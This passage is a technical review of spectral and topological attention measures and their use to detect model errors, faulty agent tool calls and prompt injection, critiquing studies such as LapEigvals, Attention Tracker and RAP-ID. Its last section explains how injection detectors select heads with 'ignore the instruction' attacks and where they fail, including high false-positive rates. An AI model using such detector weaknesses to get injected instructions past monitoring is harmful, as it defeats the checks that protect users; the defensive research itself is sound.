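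Noël also averages W over all the heads in a layer before calculating anything. (The method weights heads by their total attention, but that total is the same for every head when rows sum to 1.) Averaging can hide a split in the graphs of individual heads. Suppose one head joins token 1 to 3 and 2 to 4, and another joins 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, all with edges of 0.25. Each graph is in two separate parts, so its Fiedler value is 0, but the average of the two graphs has a Fiedler value of 0.25. A change confined to one head may therefore be hard to see in a layer's graph.

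### Measures that combine attention with token vectors

The high-frequency energy ratio, smoothness and one version of spectral entropy are computed from both the attention weights and a token signal, which assigns a number or a vector to each token. In *Geometry of Reason*, the signal is the hidden states, the vectors that represent the tokens at a given layer.

Each eigenvector of L is a pattern of numbers over the tokens, and its eigenvalue serves as a frequency. The larger the eigenvalue, the more the pattern changes between strongly connected tokens. The graph Fourier transform splits the signal into these patterns by multiplying it by the eigenvectors. The squared size of each component is its energy.

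- The high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) is the share of the total energy in the components above a cutoff. Noël places the cutoff at the middle of the list of eigenvalues by default.
- Smoothness starts from the Dirichlet energy, which is the sum xᵀLx again, with squared distances between token vectors in place of squared differences between numbers. Noël divides it by the largest value it could have for a signal of that size, which is the largest eigenvalue times the signal's total energy, and subtracts the result from 1. A value near 1 means that strongly connected tokens have similar vectors.
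- Spectral entropy applies the formula for attention entropy to the shares of energy in the components. It is 0 when one component has all the energy.

For example, the graph with two pairs, ε = 0.05 and no sink has eigenvalues 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The signal assigns one number to each token.

| Signal | Energy by component | HFER | Smoothness | Spectral entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | 16, 4, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
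| 3, 1, 3, 1 | 16, 0, 2, 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Both lines have the same attention graph and the same numbers in the signal, but the numbers are in a different order, so the two tokens of each pair match in the first line and differ in the second. Any of these measures could therefore change because of the attention weights, the token vectors or both. If a study reports only the HFER, we cannot attribute its result to attention.

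Subtracting 2 from every number in the second signal gives 1, −1, 1, −1. This removes the component at frequency zero and raises the HFER from 0.20 to 1. A vector component that all tokens share can therefore keep the HFER low. Multiplying the whole signal by a nonzero constant does not change the HFER.

The massive activations on sink tokens could distort these measures badly. In a hypothetical head where 99 tokens have equal edges to the first and none to each other, and the first token's vector is far larger than the rest, about 99% of the energy falls in the highest-frequency component, regardless of the text. The HFER is then close to 1 and the smoothness close to 0. Real layers are less extreme, but anyone using hidden states as a signal should check how much of the energy comes from the sink.

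Another weakness of spectral entropy is that it can depend on which eigenvectors are chosen. The last two eigenvalues in the example are equal, so their eigenvectors can be chosen in more than one way. One choice puts all 4 units of high-frequency energy in a single component, which would make the entropy of the second signal 0.72 bits instead of 0.92. Exact ties should be rare in real attention, but a strong sink makes many eigenvalues nearly equal, and small changes in the weights can then rearrange the eigenvectors and change the entropy.

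The names of these measures are not standardised, even within one author's work. Noël's *Catching Contamination Before Generation* uses the normalised Laplacian and a single number per token, either the length of the token's vector or a fixed weighted sum of its entries. Its HFER is the energy in a chosen top share of the components, averaged over layers 2 to 5. *Spectral Archaeology* (2026) computes spectral entropy from the Laplacian's eigenvalues, which requires no token signal, and uses it to distinguish structured connectivity from the connectivity that uniform attention produces. That paper's smoothness index is the Dirichlet energy divided by the size of the signal, so a higher index means a rougher signal, which is the reverse of smoothness in *Geometry of Reason*. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) converts spectral entropy into a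 number of equally weighted components, much as 2^H converts attention entropy into an effective number of tokens. In the example, the two signals have about 1.6 and 1.9 effective components.

### Persistent homology

A simpler way to study a graph is to keep only the edges above some threshold, then count the connected parts and the loops. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, did this with BERT to recognise machine-written text. They illustrate it with the sentence "I love you", which gives a graph of five nodes. At a threshold of 0.2, one head has six edges, all in one connected part. The number of independent loops is

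edges − nodes + connected parts

which here is 6 − 5 + 1 = 2. At a higher threshold the loops break and the graph falls into two parts, and once every edge has gone there are five.

These counts depend on the threshold, and no threshold is obviously correct. Persistent homology avoids choosing one by tracking the parts and loops across all thresholds. Kushnareva and colleagues convert each weight w into a distance 1 − w, so strong attention means a short distance. They then raise a distance limit from 0, adding each edge when the limit reaches its distance. At first every token is a separate part. A bar records how long each part lasts before it merges with another, and the set of bars is called a barcode.

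Their undirected graph has an edge between two tokens if the larger of the two attention weights between them passes the threshold. In the first three-token head, the distances are 0.3 between tokens 1 and 3, 0.4 between tokens 1 and 2, and 0.8 between tokens 2 and 3.

| Allowed distance | Edge added | Connected parts | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | tokens 1 and 3 | 2 | 0 |
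| 0.4 | tokens 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | tokens 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the first head, the bars for connected parts have lengths 0.3 and 0.4, for a total of 0.7. The total leaves out the bar for the last remaining part, which has no end because that part never merges. In the second head, both bars have length 0.05, for a total of 0.1. The barcode therefore separates two heads with almost the same Fiedler value.

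The edges that end these bars form the maximum spanning tree, which is the set of edges that connects all the tokens with the greatest total weight. If M is that total, the bars add up to (n − 1) − M. If the first token receives more than half the attention in every row, every edge of the tree connects to it, and the bars add up to the weight that the later tokens give to tokens other than the first. In a head with such a strong sink, this topological feature therefore contains the same information as the average weight on the first token.

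The total length of the bars is also a poor measure of whether a graph is split. In the four-token heads that LapEigvals could not distinguish, the total is 2.0 for the split graph and 2.25 for the connected one, because the connected graph spreads its attention over weaker edges. The longest bar is longer in the split graph, as expected, at about 1.0 compared with 0.75 in the connected one.

When computing bars for loops, software usually fills in a triangle as soon as all three of its edges are present, so the loop in the table would leave no bar. A ring of four tokens without diagonals does leave one. The connected four-token head contains such a ring, which lasts from a distance of 0.75 until the diagonals appear near 1. *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps* (2024), which looks for security flaws in program code, computes bars for both parts and loops and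 uses their number, mean length and maximum length, among other features. It also sets each edge to the larger of its two weights. Under a causal mask, this makes every edge twice as heavy as averaging does, so a Fiedler value computed from this graph would be 1.04 for the first head instead of 0.52.

Bazarova and colleagues adapted the method to compare a model's response with its prompt. They set all distances between prompt tokens to zero and add up the lengths of the remaining bars. They prove that this total equals the smallest combined distance that connects every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens. If tokens 1 and 2 are the prompt and token 3 is the response, the total is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for the first three-token head and 0.05 for the second. The total lies between 0 and the number of response tokens, so they divide by that number to compare responses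 of different lengths. They also show that if no attention weight changes by more than δ, the divided score changes by at most δ. But when the prompt contains a strong sink, the shortest link from a response token to the prompt will often lead to the sink, and the score then gives little information about which other prompt words the response drew on.

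## What spectral signals show about errors in a model's output

Researchers have mostly tested spectral measures of attention on mistakes, such as wrong answers, invalid proofs and faulty calls to software tools, rather than on attacks. These tests matter for security because they show what besides an attack can change the measures. In *Geometry of Reason*, Noël proposes that anomalies of style, content and logic all disturb the attention graph in much the same way. If so, an injected instruction, a wrong answer and a change of author could all produce the same reading, and a detector could not distinguish them.

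### Wrong answers to questions

LapEigvals, which Binkowski and colleagues published at EMNLP 2025, has the largest set of tests. Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini answered questions from six datasets, ranging from 817 questions (TruthfulQA) to 10,000 (HaluEval). GPT-4o-mini judged each answer as correct, wrong or unclear, and the researchers dropped the unclear ones. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of the remaining answers and tested it on the other 20%.

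They compared LapEigvals with three methods that use only the weight each token gives itself. AttentionScore sums its log-determinants over all heads and needs no training. The other two train a logistic regression, either on a separate log-determinant for each head or on the largest individual weights. These are the test AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | AttentionScore, untrained | Log-determinants, trained | Self-attention weights, trained | LapEigvals |
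|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| HaluEval | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| NQ-Open | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| SQuAD v2 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

LapEigvals had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.01 to 0.09. Most of the improvement over AttentionScore comes from training on labelled answers. On TriviaQA, training raises the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.84, and adding the attention each token receives from later tokens raises it to 0.89.

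LapEigvals kept its advantage when Binkowski and colleagues varied the set-up on TriviaQA. With only the 5 largest values per head, it still beat a probe trained on the 100 largest self-attention weights. Its AUROC stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 across four differently worded prompts. Using all layers worked better than using the best single layer, so the information is apparently spread through the model. For the main results, the researchers tried up to five settings of k, the number of values per head, and reported the best one without describing a separate validation set. This may have raised the scores slightly, though on TriviaQA the choice of k made little difference.

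Their significance tests are weaker evidence. On CoQA, the Laplacian eigenvalues of 87% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads differed significantly between correct and wrong answers, compared with 40% for AttentionScore. But they counted the ten largest eigenvalues from each answer as ten separate observations. Values from the same answer are not independent, so counting them separately makes small p-values more likely by itself.

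Answer length could also explain part of the result. LapEigvals divides by the number of later tokens, which corrects each token's average for length, but it then selects the largest values, and a longer text has more values to select from. If a head's values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ten largest would average about 0.95 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.97 in one of 200. If a model gives long, unfocused answers when it doesn't know the answer, a probe could learn to detect those instead of errors. GPT-4o-mini might also be more likely to label long answers as wrong, which would bias the labels in the same direction. Binkowski and colleagues varied the prompt, the temperature and the number of eigenvalues, but they did not compare correct and wrong answers of equal length.

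The probe may also be responding to the difficulty of the question. The attention matrix covers the prompt as well as the answer, so the probe could partly be recognising questions about obscure people or events. Training on one dataset and testing on another gives some indication of how much the probe depends on such features. In these tests, AUROC generally fell for all the trained methods. LapEigvals lost about as much as the others in percentage terms, but it kept the highest AUROC on every test set except TruthfulQA. A trained probe also cannot be used on a model with a different number of layers or heads.

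### Errors in text that another model wrote

Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, also found that the attention a token receives is informative, using different data and a different kind of classifier. They tried to locate the exact words in a response that its source did not support, and described each token of the response with three numbers per attention head:

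- The average incoming attention is the mean weight that later tokens give the token. They first multiply each weight by the position of the token giving it, so that perfectly even attention produces a value of 1.
- The incoming entropy measures how evenly this attention comes from different tokens.
- The outgoing entropy is the token's own attention entropy, divided by its maximum.

A small transformer turned these numbers into a label for each token. Its last layer takes neighbouring labels into account, since unsupported words tend to come in phrases. The data were about 18,000 labelled responses from RAGTruth, a collection that covers question answering, descriptions generated from structured data, and news summaries. Using the attention of Llama-3-8B, the methods reached these F1 scores out of 100:

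| Method | Questions | Descriptions from data | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | 56.3 | 55.3 | 42.7 |
| The same, with weights multiplied by vector length | 55.6 | 55.2 | 44.5 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 59.7 | 50.4 | 41.6 |
| Lookback Lens, windows of 8 tokens | 20.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Average incoming attention alone scored 54.2 for the descriptions and 40.5 for the summaries, so the two entropies added only about one or two points. Multiplying the attention weights by the length of the vectors they act on, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, helped only with summaries.

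Lookback Lens, an earlier method that Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, calculates how much of each head's attention goes to the supplied context rather than to the text generated so far, and feeds this ratio to a logistic regression. A model that attends little to its source may well be making things up. In Ogasa and Arase's tests, however, the regression labelled almost every token as supported, because unsupported tokens were rare. An F1 of 0 at one threshold doesn't show that the ratio is uninformative, since unsupported tokens could still score higher than the rest without crossing the threshold. The comparison also changes both the classifier and the features, so it's hard to say how much of the gap is due to the features. But adding the lookback ratio to Ogasa and Arase's own features didn't improve the results.

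The detector used Llama-3-8B's attention as it read responses written by six other models, including GPT-4, whose internals are not public. In one case, a summary of a news story gave the wrong dates for free entry to US national parks, and the detector marked almost exactly those dates. The attention came from a model reading the mistake, so it cannot have reflected the state of the model that made it. This makes the experiment closer to attack detection than it may appear, because a prompt is also text that the model reads but did not write. It also means that anything distinctive about the writing can affect the measurement.

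### Correct proofs and human proofs

Noël likewise had seven models read finished text, in this case 454 proofs of competition problems in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families and had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The study appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning and reports some very large effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) at layer 30 averaged 0.17 for valid proofs and 0.33 for invalid ones, a difference of 3.00 standard deviations (Cohen's d). For normal distributions with equal spread, that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98.

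People wrote all 154 proofs that the compiler accepted, and language models wrote all 300 that it did not. A detector of machine-written text would therefore have scored perfectly without checking any logic.

Noël then inspected the rejected proofs that the spectral method had classed as valid, often found the mathematics sound, and changed those labels. In some cases the compiler had run out of time or lacked a library. A manual audit of 51 proofs supported the changes, with high agreement (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect). But sound proofs that both the compiler and the spectral method had rejected would keep their old labels, because this procedure doesn't examine them, so relabelling could only raise the method's accuracy. The labels should also be the same whichever model processed the proofs, yet the number of valid proofs varied from 187 to 205 between models.

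For Llama-3.1-8B, Noël relabelled 39 proofs, or 8.6% of the total. A single threshold had a reported accuracy of 94.1%. If that threshold had classed all 39 as valid, its accuracy with the original labels would have been 85.5%.

Noël also compared groups that differ less in authorship:

| Comparison | Number of texts | Measure | Size of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and invalid proofs, relabelled | 193 and 261 | HFER, layer 30 | 3.00 |
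| Model-written proofs, sound and flawed | 16 and 16 | Fiedler value, last layer | 1.30 |
| Human proofs, intact and damaged | 154 and 40 | HFER, last layer | 1.10 |
| Informal solutions, correct and wrong | 53 and 174 | Fiedler value, layer 14 | 0.78 |

The effects are much smaller but do not disappear, and each comparison still has a weakness. The 16 sound proofs by models came from the group that the spectral method had already classed as valid, so any spectral difference from the flawed ones is partly a result of that selection. None of the other spectral measures differed significantly. Noël damaged the human proofs by deleting steps or substituting wrong lemmas, which keeps the author's style, but deleting steps also makes a proof shorter. For the informal solutions, the best threshold was right in 77.1% of cases, while calling every solution wrong would have been right in 76.6%, a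 difference of one solution out of 227. On a balanced subset of 98 solutions it reached 68.4%, which is clearly better than guessing.

A practical test also supports the study. When a model generated 16 candidate proofs for each problem, picking the one with the best HFER raised the success rate by 4.4% to 6.6%. Models wrote all the candidates, so a difference between human and machine writing can't explain the improvement.

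Simpler measures of attention did worse in the comparison of model-written proofs. Attention entropy, averaged over all heads and layers, had separated the original groups with a d of 1.36, but its d was −0.09 between the models' sound and flawed proofs. Noël concludes that it had been detecting authorship. With only 16 proofs per group, the margin of error is about 0.7 either way, which is too wide to be sure. Still, attack datasets often combine malicious prompts from one source with harmless prompts from another, and attention entropy could separate those sources just as it separated people's proofs from models' proofs.

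Choosing the best layer after seeing the results explains much less of the accuracy than authorship does. When Noël chose the threshold on one part of the data and tested it on another, accuracy was between 74% and 84%. In nested cross-validation, a stricter procedure that also uses separate data to choose the measure and the layer, accuracy was 83% to 86%, well above the roughly 57% from calling every proof invalid. For Llama-3.1-8B, valid and invalid proofs differed significantly on 156 of 160 combinations of measure and layer, even after a correction for multiple tests, but one would also expect this from two groups of text with different authors.

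It is harder to tell whether the length or difficulty of the proofs explains the accuracy. Accuracy was between 91% and 98% in each of five groups of proofs of similar length, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But Noël does not give the share of valid proofs in each group, and a group that is nearly all valid or nearly all invalid is easy to classify. Accuracy was 100% on problems from the hardest competitions, but there were only 12 of those.

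### Does Mistral's sliding window change the useful measure?

Of the seven models, Noël lists only Mistral-7B as having a sliding window. Its largest effect was in smoothness at layer 26 (d = 2.09), while its best HFER results were at layer 30 (d = 1.87) and layer 11 (d = 1.57). HFER worked best in most of the larger Llama and Qwen models. Noël attributes the difference to the sliding window and calls it "architectural determinism".

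Mistral's attention window probably doesn't explain why smoothness was its best measure. The window covers 4,096 tokens, and Noël says proofs are typically under 1,000 tokens long. At that length, every token can attend to all earlier ones, so the window removes no edges from the graph. It could have affected Mistral only indirectly, through training on longer texts. Smoothness was also the best measure in Phi-3.5-mini, which Noël lists as having full attention. The smallest Qwen model did best with spectral entropy and the smallest Llama with the Fiedler value. Nested cross-validation chose HFER for Mistral, not smoothness. The most useful measure varies between models, but we can't determine why from a single model with a window, especially since its training also differed from the others'.

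Thresholds vary even more across models. The HFER threshold from Llama-3.1-8B gave an accuracy of about 50% when applied to Phi-3.5-mini, Qwen2.5-7B or the smallest Llama. The method involves no training, but Noël recommends calibrating it on around 50 labelled examples for each new model.

The direction of a difference can also change between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, valid proofs had lower spectral entropy than invalid ones at layer 25 (1.82 against 2.45) but higher spectral entropy at layer 27 (3.03 against 2.44). An attack detector therefore could not treat high spectral entropy as suspicious in general.

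Some of the reported values are also impossible under the published formulas. Smoothness must lie between 0 and 1, yet its mean for invalid proofs is 1.005 at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and −0.144 at layer 22 of Phi-3.5-mini. The Fiedler value at the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B averages 0.547 for valid proofs, although it cannot exceed 0.51 for a text of 50 tokens, and four fifths of the proofs are at least that long. The code probably calculates something slightly different from the formulas. The values may still separate valid from invalid proofs, but they may not measure smoothness or connectivity.

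Noël also offers causal evidence from disabling induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns found earlier in a text. Disabling them in Llama-3.1-8B raised the Fiedler value in layers 4 to 10. Noël reads this as a loss of connectivity, but by the study's own definition a higher Fiedler value means a better connected graph. A simpler explanation for the rise is the way Noël disabled the heads. Setting their queries to zero makes all their scores equal and spreads their attention evenly. Such heads have a Fiedler value of 0.5, so averaging them into a layer with a lower value will tend to raise that layer's value, whether or not the model is reasoning well.

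### Tool calls and the 213 errors out of 217

AI agents act by calling tools, for example a function that transfers money between accounts. In the preprint *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, Noël (2026) tested whether the same measures can catch faulty calls, such as those with invented function names or wrong parameters, before the software executes them. The main test covers 1,000 calls each from Qwen2.5-0.5B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and between 20% and 22% of each model's calls were wrong.

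Noël's most prominent result is that a single threshold on one measure, smoothness at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, caught 213 of 217 errors, a recall of 98.2%. Noël describes the measure as a near-perfect detector, but its precision was only 23.6%. It must therefore have flagged about 903 of the 1,000 calls, including about 690 of the 783 correct ones, which is a false positive rate of about 88%. Flagging 903 calls at random would have caught about 196 of the errors. The AUROC was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

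The false positive rates in the table follow from the reported recall, precision and number of errors in the same way. "Base rate" is the precision of flagging every call.

| Model and calls | Detector | Errors caught | Precision | Base rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, general | Smoothness, layer 26 | 213 of 217 | 23.6% | 21.7% | 88% |
| Mistral, general | Spectral entropy, layer 3 | 196 of 207 | 22.0% | 20.7% | 88% |
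| Llama, finance | Spectral entropy, layer 27 | 587 of 613 | 64.4% | 61.3% | 84% |
| Llama, general | Five measures | 212 of 217 | 34.0% | 21.7% | 53% |
| Llama, finance | Three measures | 528 of 613 | 81.0% | 61.3% | 32% |
| Mistral, general | Five measures | 170 of 207 | 60.5% | 20.7% | 14% |

Most of the difference between the 64.4% precision on financial calls and the 23.6% figure comes from the base rate, since Llama got 61.3% of the financial calls wrong.

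Noël makes the same objection to perplexity, a competing method. As a detector on Qwen's calls, it reached a recall of 99% or more, but its precision only equalled the base rate, and Noël calls this recall illusory. The layer-26 result for Llama is only two percentage points above its base rate, and it doesn't support Noël's claim that Llama is a "Loud Liar" whose errors are unusually easy to detect. With each model's best combination of five measures, Llama had the lowest AUROC, at 0.85, compared with 0.88 for Qwen and 0.90 for Mistral.

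Those AUROCs suggest that the measures carry information about errors. The exact AUROCs are less certain, because Llama has 32 layers with four measures each, so there are about 265 million ways to choose five. The paper describes choosing measures, layers and thresholds on a held-out set of 50 to 100 calls, which would contain only about 10 to 20 errors at these rates. Unlike the proof study, it reports no nested cross-validation.

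Single spectral measures, each taken at its best layer, give more modest results. On the general calls, the best measure reached an AUROC of 0.78 for Llama, 0.80 for Mistral and 0.81 for Qwen. Perplexity reached 0.71 for Llama and 0.79 for Mistral. It scored 0.28 for Qwen, which the paper treats as a failure, but reversing the ranking gives 0.72. With that reversal, the best spectral measure beats perplexity by 0.01 to 0.09 across the three models, though it had the advantage of being chosen from many layers.

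One combination of five measures flagged 22 of Llama's 217 errors and none of its 783 correct calls. If it performed similarly on new calls, an agent could automatically reject the ones it flagged. This check would miss about 90% of the errors but rarely block a correct call.

Length and formatting could explain the results here too. A call with an invented function or a missing parameter may differ from a correct one in length or structure, and the study does not compare calls matched for these features. It also doesn't run LapEigvals on the same calls, although it cites that work as support for the spectral approach.

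The two lines of research report different effects of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Binkowski and colleagues found that wrong answers became easier to detect at higher temperatures, even with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. In Noël's tests on Qwen's tool calls, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the AUROC of smoothness from 0.81 to 0.67 but raised that of the Fiedler value from 0.66 to 0.75. Temperature changes which text the model produces, and probably which kinds of mistakes it makes, but it isn't used to calculate attention weights. The measures must therefore depend on more than whether an output is right or wrong.

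## How attention shifts under prompt injection

An injected instruction can gain attention weight only if other tokens lose it, so several detectors measure how much attention the original instruction still receives. These detectors can separate attacks from harmless data very well, but they do worse when the harmless text also contains instructions, as it often does in practice.

### How Attention Tracker works

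Hung and colleagues made heat mams of attention in Llama-3-8B, summing each head's attention weights from the prompt's last token to the instruction. In some heads, this sum was much lower with attack data than with normal data, as attention shifted to the injected text. They call this the distraction effect. Many heads do not show it, so their detector, Attention Tracker, must first find those that do.

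To find them, GPT-4 writes 30 random sentences. Each sentence serves as the data for a trivial instruction to say some random word. For the attack version, a short request to ignore that instruction and say another word follows the sentence. Every head then has 30 normal and 30 attack measurements of the weight on the instruction, with means μ_N and μ_A and standard deviations σ_N and σ_A. The method selects a head if

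(μ_N − 4σ_N) − (μ_A + 4σ_A) > 0

In a made-up example, one head gives the instruction a mean weight of 0.60 on normal inputs and 0.20 on attacks, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. Its score is 0.48 − 0.36 = 0.12, so it qualifies. Another head has means of 0.60 and 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05 for both. Its score is 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, so it doesn't qualify, even though its means are six standard deviations apart. When the two standard deviations are equal, a head qualifies only if its means are more than eight standard deviations apart.

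For a new prompt, Attention Tracker computes a focus score by averaging the attention weight on the instruction over the selected heads. If three heads give the instruction weights of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.50, the focus score is 0.55. If an injected sentence reduces these weights to 0.15, 0.30 and 0.15, the score falls to 0.20, and a threshold of 0.4 would flag the prompt. The check needs no extra run because the model already computes these weights when it processes the prompt. It also needs no training on known attacks.

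Hung and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. Open-Prompt-Injection combines five text tasks, such as correcting grammar and spotting spam, with injected tasks and four styles of attack, for a total of 2,000 queries. The deepset collection has no separate instructions, so they put the same dummy instruction, to say a meaningless string, before every prompt. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | Parameters | Open-Prompt-Injection | deepset |
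|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1.5 billion | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Phi-3 | 3 billion | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Neither of the two trained text classifiers in the comparison did well on both datasets. Prompt-Guard scored 0.97 on Open-Prompt-Injection but 0.75 on deepset, and Protect AI's detector scored 0.69 and 0.90 respectively. With a dozen or so alternative wordings of the dummy instruction, the smallest model's AUROC on deepset ranged from 0.89 to 0.98.

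The choice of heads matters much more. Hung and colleagues varied the number of standard deviations in the selection rule, using Llama 3 and deepset:

| Selection rule | Share of heads selected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 100% | 0.821 |
| 2 standard deviations | 10.4% | 0.906 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.1% | 0.985 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.3% | 0.986 |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.1% | 0.869 |

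Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so the best result uses about three of them, and the drop in the last line comes from using only one. The default margin of four did best on this test set, which could make the result slightly optimistic, but a margin of three did almost as well.

The signal also gets weaker outside the sentences used to select the heads. On those sentences, the selection rule guarantees that the mean focus scores for normal and attack inputs are more than eight standard deviations apart, if both groups vary equally. For Gaussian distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.986 corresponds to a gap of about 3.1 standard deviations. The heads still work on new data, but the margin is much smaller, and a method with a fixed threshold depends on that margin.

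Every attack in the selection set is longer than its normal counterpart, which could by itself lower the attention weight on the instruction. Hung and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 by pairing the same instruction with harmless data of different lengths. The focus score fell only slightly as the data got longer. Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain the drop under attack, at least in the heads they selected and at the lengths they tried.

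### Whether the shift makes the model obey

Hung and colleagues argue that the distraction effect makes models obey injections. Besides the heat maps, their main evidence is that attacks tend to succeed more often when they draw more attention away from the instruction. They measured this correlation across all heads, for several attack styles on part of Open-Prompt-Injection.

This correlation could partly reflect text length. The attack styles place different text before the injected instruction, and the combined attack adds more than any of the others because it joins their separators. The paper's check on length used the focus score of the selected heads, whereas this comparison uses all heads. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same attack, with text of the same length, would be more informative.

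The paper also reports no intervention on the attention weights, which it would need to support its causal wording. Only about three heads are selected in Llama 3, so it would be easy to knock out those heads' attention to the injected sentence, or to patch in their attention patterns from a clean run. It would be surprising if so few heads accounted for the whole effect, but they might.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers a competing explanation, which attributes prompt injection to how models infer the role of a piece of text. On this account, a model can mistake an injected sentence for a real instruction because of how the sentence is written. If this is right, the shift in attention may result from the mistake rather than cause it.

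The two accounts are partly compatible. If injected text has keys similar to those of a genuine instruction, a query that picks out instructions will give both high scores, and the softmax will divide the attention weight between them. The attention shift would then be part of how the confusion affects the output. But the confusion could also reach the output through other heads or the feed-forward networks, and Attention Tracker would work just as well in that case.

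A low focus score doesn't establish that attention moved to the injected text. If the instruction's share of attention in some head falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the missing 0.2 may have gone to the injected sentence, the rest of the data or an attention sink. Hung and colleagues' heat maps show attention moving to the injected text in the examples they chose. Reporting how much attention each part of the prompt receives across the whole dataset would show how typical those examples are.

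### Harder attacks and ordinary requests

In 2025, Google DeepMind tested Attention Tracker against more realistic attacks on Gemma-2-9B, one of the five models in the original study. The model worked as an email assistant that could call functions, and automated search methods produced emails meant to make it send out private data. At a threshold set for high detection, with a 10% false positive rate, Attention Tracker caught 87% of the attacks from one search method and 69% of those from another that wrote more fluent text. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal spread, these rates would imply AUROCs of about 0.96 and 0.90, compared with 0.99 in the original study.

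The 10% is the highest false positive rate for any single harmless email, so the typical rate may well have been lower. A stricter threshold kept false positives low but missed many of the fluent attacks. ShieldGemma, a separate text classifier, caught most attacks of both kinds without false positives. Attention Tracker's scores for attacks and harmless emails formed clearly different distributions, so the distraction effect is not limited to simple requests to ignore an instruction. However, the distributions overlap, which makes the effect hard to use for detection.

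Yang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *RAP-ID*, found a much more serious problem. They ran Attention Tracker on Qwen3-8B and compared it with RAP-ID, their own detector, on several sets of attacks and on two collections of ordinary requests, Alpaca and Dolly:

| Inputs flagged | Attention Tracker | RAP-ID |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (attacks) | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| InjecAgent (attacks) | 80.8% | 26.2% |
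| Open-Prompt-Injection (attacks) | 78.5% | 73.2% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 62.5% | 1.4% |
| Dolly (benign) | 49.1% | 2.4% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that Attention Tracker flags any strong shift of attention, which is close to what its design implies. It treats everything after the instruction as data, but in Alpaca the text after the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) is a request the model is supposed to carry out. Attention can be expected to move from the system prompt to a request such as "List three uses for vinegar". A stricter threshold would have reduced the false positives but risked missing more attacks, and the one in this test already missed over a fifth of those in Open-Prompt-Injection. Hung and colleagues had reported almost perfect AUROCs on that benchmark with other models.

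### RAP-ID and the ratio of user to system attention

RAP-ID also uses a measure of diverted attention that Yang and colleagues call counterfactual gain (CG). For each token in the user's message, CG is the total attention weight on user text divided by the total on the system prompt, averaged over the heads of two chosen layers. Despite its name, CG doesn't involve a counterfactual run with anything removed or replaced.

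Two other signals are meant to tell attacks from ordinary requests. Directive likeness (DL) compares a token's key with the average key from 50 different system prompts, and is positive if the two are similar enough. Policy conflict (PC) measures how likely the model is to produce words from a list of about 2,000 associated with violence, crime and similar risks, and how sharply that probability rises. The score for a token is

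25 × DL × log(1 + CG) + PC

and RAP-ID flags a message to Qwen3-8B if any token scores above 0.566. With natural logarithms, a token with DL = 0.05 and CG = 3 scores 1.73 before adding PC, and one with the same DL but CG = 0.3 scores only 0.33. If DL is zero, even a complete shift of attention adds nothing. This fits the role-confusion account quite well, because text needs to look like a system instruction before its hold on attention counts against it.

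The measure of diverted attention depends heavily on whether it counts the attention sink as part of the system prompt. Suppose a token gives 0.80 of its attention to the sink at the first token of the prompt, 0.05 to the rest of the system prompt and 0.15 to the user's message. The ratio of attention on the user's message to attention on the system prompt is 0.18 with the sink included and 3 without it. Tokens late in a long message also have more user text to attend to, which tends to raise the ratio regardless of the message's content.

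Yang and colleagues tested the contribution of each signal by removing it. To remove the attention ratio, they replaced the factor log(1 + CG) with 1 and kept the threshold at 0.566. RAP-ID then flagged 99.9% of the attacks in Open-Prompt-Injection but also 98.5% of the harmless Alpaca requests. They take this as confirmation that the ratio distinguishes following an instruction from overriding one. However, removing the factor also puts the scores on a larger scale. In the example above, the token with CG = 0.3 would score 1.25 instead of 0.33 and cross the threshold for that reason alone. A new threshold might have restored much of the performance, so this result can't show how much information the ratio adds.

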